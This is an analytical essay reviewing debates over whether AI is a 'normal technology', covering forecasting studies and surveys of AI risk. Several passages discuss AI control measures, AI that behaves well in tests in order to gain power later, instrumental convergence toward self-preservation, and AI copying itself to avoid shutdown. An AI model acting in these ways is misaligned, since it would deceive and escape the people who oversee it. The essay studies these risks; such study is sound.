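The limits are stricter where mistakes can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because newer ones are harder to check. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's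 own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so the test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

AI also learns more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they couldn't practise freely on public roads.

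### Power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual idea of superintelligence because they think the intelligence of different species can't be ranked on a single scale. They think the danger depends on power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the power of AI alone should be compared with that of people using AI.

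Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess, where a person adds almost nothing to what a computer can do alone. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Scott Alexander and his colleagues disagree in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the fullest reply to the essay. They expect some future AI to be plainly more intelligent than people, just as a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than a person, even though it can be hard to decide whether a long, thin snake is. They add that the best human forecasters keep improving, so today's best are unlikely to have reached the limit of forecasting skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this supports their own view, because people improve by using better tools, including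 AI. But that leaves open whether people will keep adding anything to what AI can do alone, or whether more tasks will become like chess, where they no longer do.

If people with AI do stay ahead, controlling AI becomes an ordinary job. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns and "least privilege", the security rule that nobody gets more access than a task requires. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would soon approve them without checking. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, much as many factory workers now supervise machines. They argue that companies will also want to control AI well, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good for business.

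### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

That commercial incentive is also the main reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to prevent accidents, with regulation filling the gaps. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was the most cautious of four leading companies and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But four companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample. Social media companies faced few consequences for the harm their recommendation systems may have done, because that harm is much harder to trace to a product than a car crash is.

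An arms race could weaken the incentive to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies in many industries, including steamboats and meatpacking, have raced to cut safety costs, and that regulation ended those races by making companies pay for the harm they caused. They don't expect countries to race in the same way, because a country that allows unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare this to nuclear power, which had no arms race, unlike nuclear weapons.

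But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay. The AI Futures Project objects that the military is central to any arms race, and that the US military depends on AI from civilian companies. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Their reassurance about arms races therefore doesn't cover the false warnings and mistaken retaliation that could start a nuclear war.

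On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers cannot train a model to refuse every harmful request, because the model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email, for example, might be used for marketing or for phishing (using fake messages to steal passwords). The best defences against phishing are therefore email filters, secure browsers and trained staff, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

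Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar defences to help against misaligned AI, and they consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative danger. The classic example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world to make more of them. They reply that nobody would give such a system much power, because it would fail earlier tests. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

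The argument assumes that companies test carefully and respond to failures. In July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent sexual material for hours. The company briefly took it offline, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it for facts. The AI Futures Project cites this as a case in which a system that took an instruction to avoid political correctness too literally still reached the public. A system might also behave well in tests to gain power later. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deception "a mere engineering problem" and note that developers can inspect a model's internal workings and use other AI to catch it. METR's doubts about Anthropic's tests suggest that the problem is still unsolved.

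Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if research might show that the true risk is zero. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that nobody can know in advance. The AI Futures Project replies that learning unknown facts, such as a leader's secret plans for an invasion, could settle that question too. The project is right that the two risks differ only in degree. Even if the distinction held, research might also show that a speculative risk is large.

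### What the conclusion rests on

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim in any of these arguments that deep learning will fail. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they complain about readers who adopted their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. They expect slow effects even if abilities keep improving rapidly, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their thesis. They also apply the thesis to every kind of AI, including kinds that replace LLMs. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, cites an interview in which Narayanan imagines chief executives handing most big decisions to AI, which would require systems far more capable than today's.

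So in the calculation for 2040, doubt about deep learning moves probability between the routes to AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor's case would lower the risk attached to each route. If better institutions and defences halved the risk from AGI, from 10% to 5%, the total in the opening example would fall from 8.2% to 4.2%, with no change in how likely AGI is. That is slightly lower than the 4.6% total under the most reassuring version of doubt about deep learning.

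A person can accept either view without the other. Byrnes doubts LLMs at least as strongly as any critic, but he expects their replacement to become superintelligent before many people use it, so slow adoption would protect nobody. Someone else could expect scaled-up LLMs to match human experts by 2030 and still trust hospitals, courts and regulators to limit what those systems may do. A person can also accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view on the economy without their view on safety, or the reverse. Slow adoption supports their economic view, but their safety view depends mainly on their claim that people can control AI without solving alignment.

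### Resilience and non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend addressing catastrophic risks through resilience, society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm. They contrast it with non-proliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences for developers, export controls on chips, and bans on "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download.

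Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that non-proliferation can last. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and falling costs let more of them do so every year. Governments would need ever harsher measures to stop them. Restricting AI to a few companies would also concentrate power and create single points of failure, since one flaw in a widely used model could expose everything built on it. Similarly, computer worms spread in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

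Some policies help however AI turns out, while others involve a trade-off:

| Policy | If AI is normal | If AI could escape human control |
|---|---|---|
| Accident reporting and protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Better security for hospitals and power grids | Helps | Helps, but perhaps not against a far more capable AI |
| Open release of powerful models | Helps by spreading defensive tools and increasing competition | May make a dangerous system impossible to contain |
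| Licences limiting who may build powerful models | Harms by concentrating power | May help to contain the danger |

Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote open models for now and be ready to change course. Changing course would be hard, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But restrictions can also be hard to undo, since governments may not want to give up new powers.

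The AI Futures Project thinks the essay exaggerates the conflict. It says hardly any safety group wants to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and it expects companies to reach dangerous abilities long before open projects do. Rules for the largest developers, or a treaty between the United States and China, could reduce both the concentration of power and the risk from misaligned AI. The project also doubts that wider access makes crises easier to manage. A government that wanted to cut off terrorists' money quickly would rather deal with a few large banks than thousands of cryptocurrencies.

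In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had asked whether AI was normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted their view of the labour market but thought the risks might justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products.

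They reply that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was feasible partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also recall that the US government restricted encryption software in the 1990s, fearing that criminals would use it. It later lifted the restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

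Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of resilience is the early internet. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down major websites. People responded with safer browsers, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. Later, programs called "fuzzers" found software flaws automatically, on a scale no person could match. Anyone could use them for free, including attackers, yet they became a standard tool of defence.

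To defend against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access may help in the short run by giving defenders time. If that time is only a few months, what defenders do with it matters more than the restriction. Their preferred policy, building resilience, relies on government action. They admit that the US government's efforts have been underwhelming so far, because resilience requires agencies, legislators and many private organisations to work together.

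### Fast adopters

The AI Futures Project's main objection to the slow-adoption argument is that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis software, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their employers' involvement. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

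Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures mix risky uses with routine ones. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 12% and 76% figures are so far apart that the surveys must have covered different people or counted different things. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

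In the AI Futures Project's scenario, however, it would make little difference if most doctors ignored AI, because the users who matter are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few regulations and have plenty of staff who know how to use AI. If they automate their own research, AI abilities could rise very quickly while everyone else is still deciding whether to adopt earlier systems.

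A more capable AI could also help with adaptation by writing the software that connects it to a hospital's records, training the staff and redesigning the workflow. Suppose adoption would take 20 years, with 12 years of expert work and 8 years of trials, construction and waiting for new laws. If AI made the expert work ten times faster, adoption would take 9.2 years. Speeding up the expert work further could not bring the total below 8 years unless the other steps also became faster. Narayanan and Kapoor stress those other steps. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. The AI Futures Project answers that a superintelligence could persuade officials to cut red tape, which again depends on whether AI can be much more persuasive than people.

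In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything people can, including managing other AIs, the job Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep. This is probably right about jobs but less convincing about safety, because people could, if they insisted, keep the legal authority to stop a system that does the work better than they do.

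Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their reply to Thompson that slow adoption gives no protection against attackers. Criminals don't need approval from a procurement department or safety regulator. Slow adoption can even increase the danger, because defenders such as schools, hospitals and small government agencies are often slow to adopt AI. They may take years to use it to find weaknesses in their systems, while an attacker can start the day a model comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how much governments spend to help the defenders.

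Narayanan and Kapoor also describe what they consider the median outcome, and a good median forecast can leave out most of the danger. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI is a normal technology, in which case the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.5%, and a 20% chance that it isn't, in which case the risk is 20%. The total risk is 4.4%, and about nine tenths of it comes from the less likely case. They give no probability for that case, partly because they consider such estimates too unreliable to guide policy. But they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

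### Agreement with the authors of *AI 2027*

In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that it would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

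This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance depend more on what AI can do than their guide suggests. Rapid progress in general doesn't threaten their thesis, but strong AGI by 2035 would. They don't expect it, because they think no company can produce it in a laboratory, for instance by scaling LLMs, and that it would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. A reader who doubts that AGI would have to learn this way has much less reason to accept the rest of their argument.

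The two sides agreed more readily on policy. They say alignment is unsolved, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. They also agree that a rapid rise in AI abilities would be dangerous if a company kept it secret. The AI Futures Project had already called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". The remaining disagreement is largely about whether control without alignment would still work on strong AGI.

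Their shared forecasts have held up less well. The statement said strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, their group thought such AI could well arrive before 2028.

### Has adoption been slow?

The economy in 2026 looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Thompson found average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. The historian Lee Vinsel reached a similar conclusion in November, writing in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

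This is weak evidence for decades of gradual change, since *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would look normal at this stage. Much adoption would not show up in growth figures anyway. If AI's share of working hours had quadrupled from the low estimate for 2024, it would still be only 2%, and the total gain in productivity would be about half a percentage point. Many economists expect AI's economic effects to grow. In July 2026, a group including sixteen Nobel laureates warned in *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster.

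Adoption inside AI companies is a better test, and it has been quick. The joint statement predicted that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so", because other parts would become bottlenecks. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly thanks to AI, is some evidence against that prediction, but doesn't refute it, because the estimate is uncertain and the statement never defined "dramatically". Still, the estimate does show that slow adoption in hospitals and courts need not slow the companies that build AI.

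Narayanan and Kapoor now give AI self-improvement more attention. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it. In July 2026 Narayanan told an AI conference that people should take it seriously, though he still expected no laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). In November the two founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that it is needed partly to gather evidence on the prospects for self-improvement and the speed of adoption. They still call resilience the most neglected defence.

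## Whether doubters worry less, from a survey and a forecasting study

Byrnes, Narayanan and Kapoor show that doubt about LLMs and calm about AI can come apart, but a few prominent thinkers can't show how most doubters reason. Nor can the AAAI survey's 76%, because the AAAI did not ask about danger. Severin Field asked researchers about both the methods and the danger, and published the results in January 2025 in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

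### Doubt and concern in the same people

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About 10% replied, and the final sample was 111 people. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including these four:

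| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

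Many respondents combined doubt with concern. Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, so 73% disagreed or were neutral. Since 77% wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least half of the sample must have been in both groups. That is at least two thirds of the people who did not endorse existing methods.

By the same arithmetic, at least 19% said both that AGI was too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Those answers are compatible if the catastrophe could come from AI that isn't general. The respondent who thought neural techniques could never produce AGI added that people might still use AI where it doesn't belong, such as in direct control of a car.

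The 77% is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks. Respondents could agree that researchers "should be concerned" without committing to a probability or to any particular effort, and some of those who agreed also called the risks overstated. Field also acknowledges that people who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

### How weak the links are

Field also calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that one answer does not help to predict the other. Agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about had a correlation of −0.31 with belief in existing methods, 0.33 with calling the risks overstated, and −0.24 with saying that researchers should be concerned. All three have the sign one would expect from the doubters' argument.

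But these correlations are weak. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one answer that the other can predict. That share is about a tenth for the first two correlations and 6% for the third. Suppose someone knew only whether a respondent was in the more or less confident half of the sample on existing methods. With a correlation of −0.31, they could correctly guess which half the respondent was in on AGI's distance about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figures are also imprecise. Field's significance tests imply that only about 80 people rated both statements, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to −0.5.

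A few people contribute a good deal to these correlations. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so apparently only seven of them rated the statements, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship on which Field did the study. They had the most confidence in existing methods and were the most worried. The gap between those seven and everyone else accounts for roughly a fifth of the correlation with existing methods and nearly a third of the correlation with overstated risks. On the other hand, a single answer on a five-point scale is a crude measure of what someone believes, which usually makes correlations look weaker than they are.

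A bigger problem is that the wording "too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a view about dates with a view about concern. Someone who expected AGI in 2080 and thought it well worth worrying about would have to disagree with the statement. The correlation of 0.33 therefore partly reflects the unsurprising fact that people who don't worry about AGI don't worry about catastrophes from advanced AI.

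The best test of the doubters' argument would be the correlation between belief in existing methods and calling the risks overstated. Field does not report it in the paper. He gives full correlations only for the statement about AGI's distance and one about the welfare of AI systems, and refers readers to an online repository for the rest. The two relevant correlations he does report are consistent with any value from almost −1 to about +0.8. If doubt about methods affected people's view of the risk only by making AGI seem distant, the correlation would be about −0.31 × 0.33, or −0.1. Doubt about methods would then predict only 1% of the variation in how people saw the risk.

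Field thinks a different division matters more. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people could always turn off, while others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Field suggests that many in the first group don't know the arguments. Respondents more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI with almost any goal would seek resources and try to survive, were less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). That link is weaker than the one between expecting AGI to be far off and calling the risks overstated, and it may arise because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also randomly assigned participants short readings, including one by Russell, and their views hardly changed. A reading of under five minutes is a modest test, but the result doesn't support the idea that ignorance explains most of the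 disagreement.

### Sceptics who expect powerful AI

Two months of argument had little more effect in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events. In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 people who thought AI was unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who were much more worried. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. A journal article on the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

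Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and the other two were experts. FRI chose the sceptics partly because each had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It chose concerned participants it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants wrote forecasts, debated online and tried to summarise each other's arguments in video calls.

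The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Both groups could describe the other side's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

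FRI also asked about "powerful AI", meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median answers were:

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI by 2100, but not widely used | 20% | 4% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
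| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics were slightly more confident than the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive this century. If an existential catastrophe requires powerful AI, the medians imply that the risk once such AI exists is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. A sceptic who became certain that powerful AI was coming would raise their estimate of the total risk only from 0.12% to 0.13%. The concerned group's estimate of the total risk is more than 160 times the sceptics', and doubt about whether powerful AI will arrive explains none of that gap.

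The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period, but partly because "severe harm" covers more than extinction. It includes a halving of the world's population, and a fall in typical life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10, when the median country stood at 5.7. The sceptics also expected the harm later, giving it a 7.6% chance before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% between 2200 and 3023, while the concerned group gave it 35%, 3% and 1%. (These are medians of separate answers, so they don't add up exactly to the totals in the table.) Almost all of the sceptics' risk before 2100 came from people living badly rather than dying out. Their medians for the three listed kinds of extinction (through misuse, an AI's own intentions or accident) add up to only 0.06%.

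Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their views on risk, not on deep learning. Their study shows that people can think an AI catastrophe very unlikely without doubting that powerful AI is coming. It can't show how common such people are, or whether doubting LLMs would make someone less worried. With only 11 people in each group, a few different recruits could have changed the medians. The study also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which leaves out the loss of human power that Cappelen and colleagues include.

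### The steps after powerful AI

The sceptics gave several reasons why powerful AI need not lead quickly to AI dominance. People might still be needed for the remaining 5% of tasks, just as self-driving cars took years to handle rare situations. Robots might lag far behind software. Companies might find powerful AI too expensive to use widely, or societies might decide not to. Some also shared Marcus's view that people are too spread out for an AI to easily kill everyone.

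Sceptics also argued that AI could have a vast number of possible goals and that few would give it a reason to kill everyone. The concerned participants replied that people could be in the way of almost any goal, since they control resources and could build a rival AI. On regulation, sceptics expected governments and companies to respond to early accidents much as an immune system responds to an infection, while concerned participants pointed to the slow response to climate change.

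Doubt about methods did play some part. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Gus, doubted that scaling existing models would produce an AI with a will of its own, and expected that new conceptual breakthroughs would be needed. Gus put the risk at 0.5%. A concerned participant, Ume, also thought that more computing power alone would not turn existing models into superintelligence, but expected a clever combination of known methods to be enough. Ume initially put the risk at 60%. Although both doubted scaling, their estimates differed by a factor of 120, partly because they disagreed about what would have to replace it.

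Another sceptic still thought that current models were "very far away" from the general intelligence needed for an existential threat, but raised their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 0.12%. They were uncertain where AI would go next, and it had 77 years left to develop. This tiny increase came from taking other routes to AGI more seriously.

The sceptics may also have had some doubt about AGI despite their agreement about "powerful AI". The definition of "powerful AI" covers only cognitive work, and an AI can exceed people in 95% of domains and still be unable to run a company. The sceptics gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, compared with 43% from the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues list how long AI would take to far exceed human ability in all relevant domains as one of the main sources of disagreement. The sceptics'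 remaining doubts about AI's abilities concerned the last few abilities and the speed of change after most of the others had arrived.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best candidate was a finding by METR, or a similar group, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Gus and another sceptic said they would raise their risk estimates to 5% if it happened. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce a typical pair's disagreement by only about 5% on average. Many milestones in AI ability mattered even less. Six of the nine sceptics who considered AI solving new mathematical problems said it would not affect their estimate. AI has since solved some famous ones, which by their own account gives those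 six no reason to worry more.

The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of this disagreement to assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after humans arrived.

### The forecasters' record on AI progress

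The sceptics came from a larger Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tournament in 2022, in which 169 people forecast short- and long-term risks to humanity. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

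These errors weren't part of a general pessimism about technology, since both groups had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of each group did no better than a formula that extended current trends. The four AI results also don't amount to four independent tests, because the rapid improvement of LLMs probably explains them all.

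This record is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' late dates for AI, including 2450. It is a weaker reason to distrust their estimate of existential risk, which did not depend on powerful AI being unlikely. Their estimate of severe harm depends more on dates. If half the probability that the sceptics put on severe harm after 2100 moved to before 2100, the chance of severe harm this century would rise from 7.6% to about 24%. An earlier danger also leaves less time to prepare, though the sceptics might reply that the same tools would arrive earlier too.

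The results don't prove the worried side right either. FRI found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how much existential risk they saw. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The researchers suggest that people on both sides look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody can check the forecast for decades.

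### What researchers worry about most

A much larger survey seems to contradict Field's 77%. Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%, followed by other misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%.

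The two surveys measured different things. Field asked people whether they agreed with a statement about catastrophe, while the London team asked them to name their greatest worry, without suggesting answers. A researcher who thought AI had a 5% chance of ending humanity could still name misinformation, because it is already happening. Another could name existential risk while thinking it very unlikely, because the loss would be so large. Karanam's conclusion that researchers mostly worry about immediate problems is a fair description of what comes to mind first, but it doesn't show that they think existential risk is low.

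The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted worries about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately. Including them would bring the share to about 10% at most, since one answer could fall into several categories. "Malicious use" could mean anything from fraud to a biological weapon, and Karanam notes that few people who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant.

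Experts rank the risks differently when asked about severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. They expected dangerous capabilities to cause some of the five most severe harms of the next five years. The surveys had different participants, questions and methods, so they don't show that experts became more worried from one to the next.

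The data from Field and FRI are also old for a fast-moving subject. The FRI participants made their forecasts more than a year before the first reasoning models, and Field's paper came out before most of the recent growth in what AI agents can do. Some of the people who said AGI was too far away in Field's survey may now think otherwise. Neither study includes a follow-up with the same people to see whether those who lost their doubts about deep learning also became more worried.

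### What people infer and what they ought to infer

Even a perfect correlation between doubt and calm would not show that doubt justifies calm, because every doubter might be forgetting that AGI could arrive by another route. A correlation of zero would not show that the inference is wrong, either. Someone who moves all the probability taken from deep learning to "no AGI", as in the opening example, should worry less. If they stay just as worried and have no other reason for worry, they have failed to draw a conclusion that follows from their own beliefs.

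Low concern about AI danger might also lead to doubt about LLMs. Someone who finds talk of extinction absurd may welcome reports of LLMs' mistakes and remember them longer. Or a distrust of bold predictions could cause both, making people doubt both that LLMs will become AGI and that AGI will kill everyone. Field asked the questions only once before the reading, so his correlations can't show which explanation is right.

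A better survey would ask each person for every part of the opening sum and, separately, for the total risk. Researchers could then compare the stated total with the total calculated from the other answers to see whether doubters had reasoned correctly from their own beliefs.

Rosenberg and colleagues ran a simpler check of this kind. Participants gave a probability for an event before 2030, for a catastrophe by 2100, and for a catastrophe if the event happened. Someone who gives the event a 20% chance, and a catastrophe after it a 10% chance, can't consistently put the total risk below 2%. Only six of 647 sets of answers still broke this rule after participants had a chance to revise them. The forecasters were nearly always consistent, but this check rules out little, since total risk estimates of 0.12% and 20% can both pass it.

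No question in that exercise was about deep learning failing, but the closest was about a fall in AI investment before 2030, which could happen if LLMs disappointed investors. Six of the eight concerned participants who answered said such a fall would make them less worried about a catastrophe by 2100, as did five of the nine sceptics. But investment can also fall because of a recession, and the question did not cover where AGI would come from afterwards.

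## High stakes as a reason to prepare despite doubt

A person can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still want to prepare for one, just as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. Hospitals test many patients for heart attacks that turn out to be indigestion, because sending one real case home would be so much worse. For doubt about deep learning, the argument runs:

1. The doubt may be wrong, or AGI may arrive soon by another route.
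2. If AI turns out to be dangerous and nobody has prepared, people could lose everything.
3. If AI turns out to be harmless, preparation wastes only what it cost.
4. That cost is small compared with the possible loss.
5. Therefore people should prepare, even if they think the doubt is probably right.

The argument also assumes that preparation would reduce the risk. Step 4 is true of only some kinds of preparation, since a research grant costs far less than a worldwide halt to AI development.

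In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) gives a deliberately minimal version of the argument for fellow philosophers who don't think the subject is worth discussing. He argues that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence, and that reasonable people should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. Since nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long, he thinks the risk calls for urgent research and some precautions, though he doesn't specify which precautions.

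Chappell's 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance that it causes a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe after arrival is 10%, the overall risk is 1 in 1,000. If it is 0.13%, as the sceptics' forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study imply for powerful AI, the overall risk is about 1 in 77,000. So a 1% chance of arrival is a good reason to look into the danger, but it isn't enough to determine how much to spend on it.

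The commenter fergusq rejects even the 1%. He thinks LLMs are not on the way to general AI, so their progress is no evidence that it is near, and he puts the chance of finding another route in any given decade far below 1%. He points out that Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated hopes for computing machines in 1843, about a century before the first general-purpose electronic computer. Chappell answers that Lovelace could have been 99% sure of a long delay and still given rapid progress a 1% chance.

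Another commenter, David Mathers, adds that nobody should be nearly certain about a hard question on which other well-informed people disagree. This is a good reply to doubt about deep learning in particular. Suppose someone is 95% sure that LLMs are irrelevant to superintelligence, but thinks that if LLMs were relevant, superintelligence would have a 20% chance of arriving within a decade. The 5% chance that LLMs are relevant then adds one percentage point to the probability of superintelligence within a decade, before counting any other route.

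### Treating uncertainty as safety

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future that people might imagine, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

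Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), whose title refers to Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The fallacy is reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander says people had long made the same mistake about timing, assuming AGI was far off because they didn't know when it would arrive.

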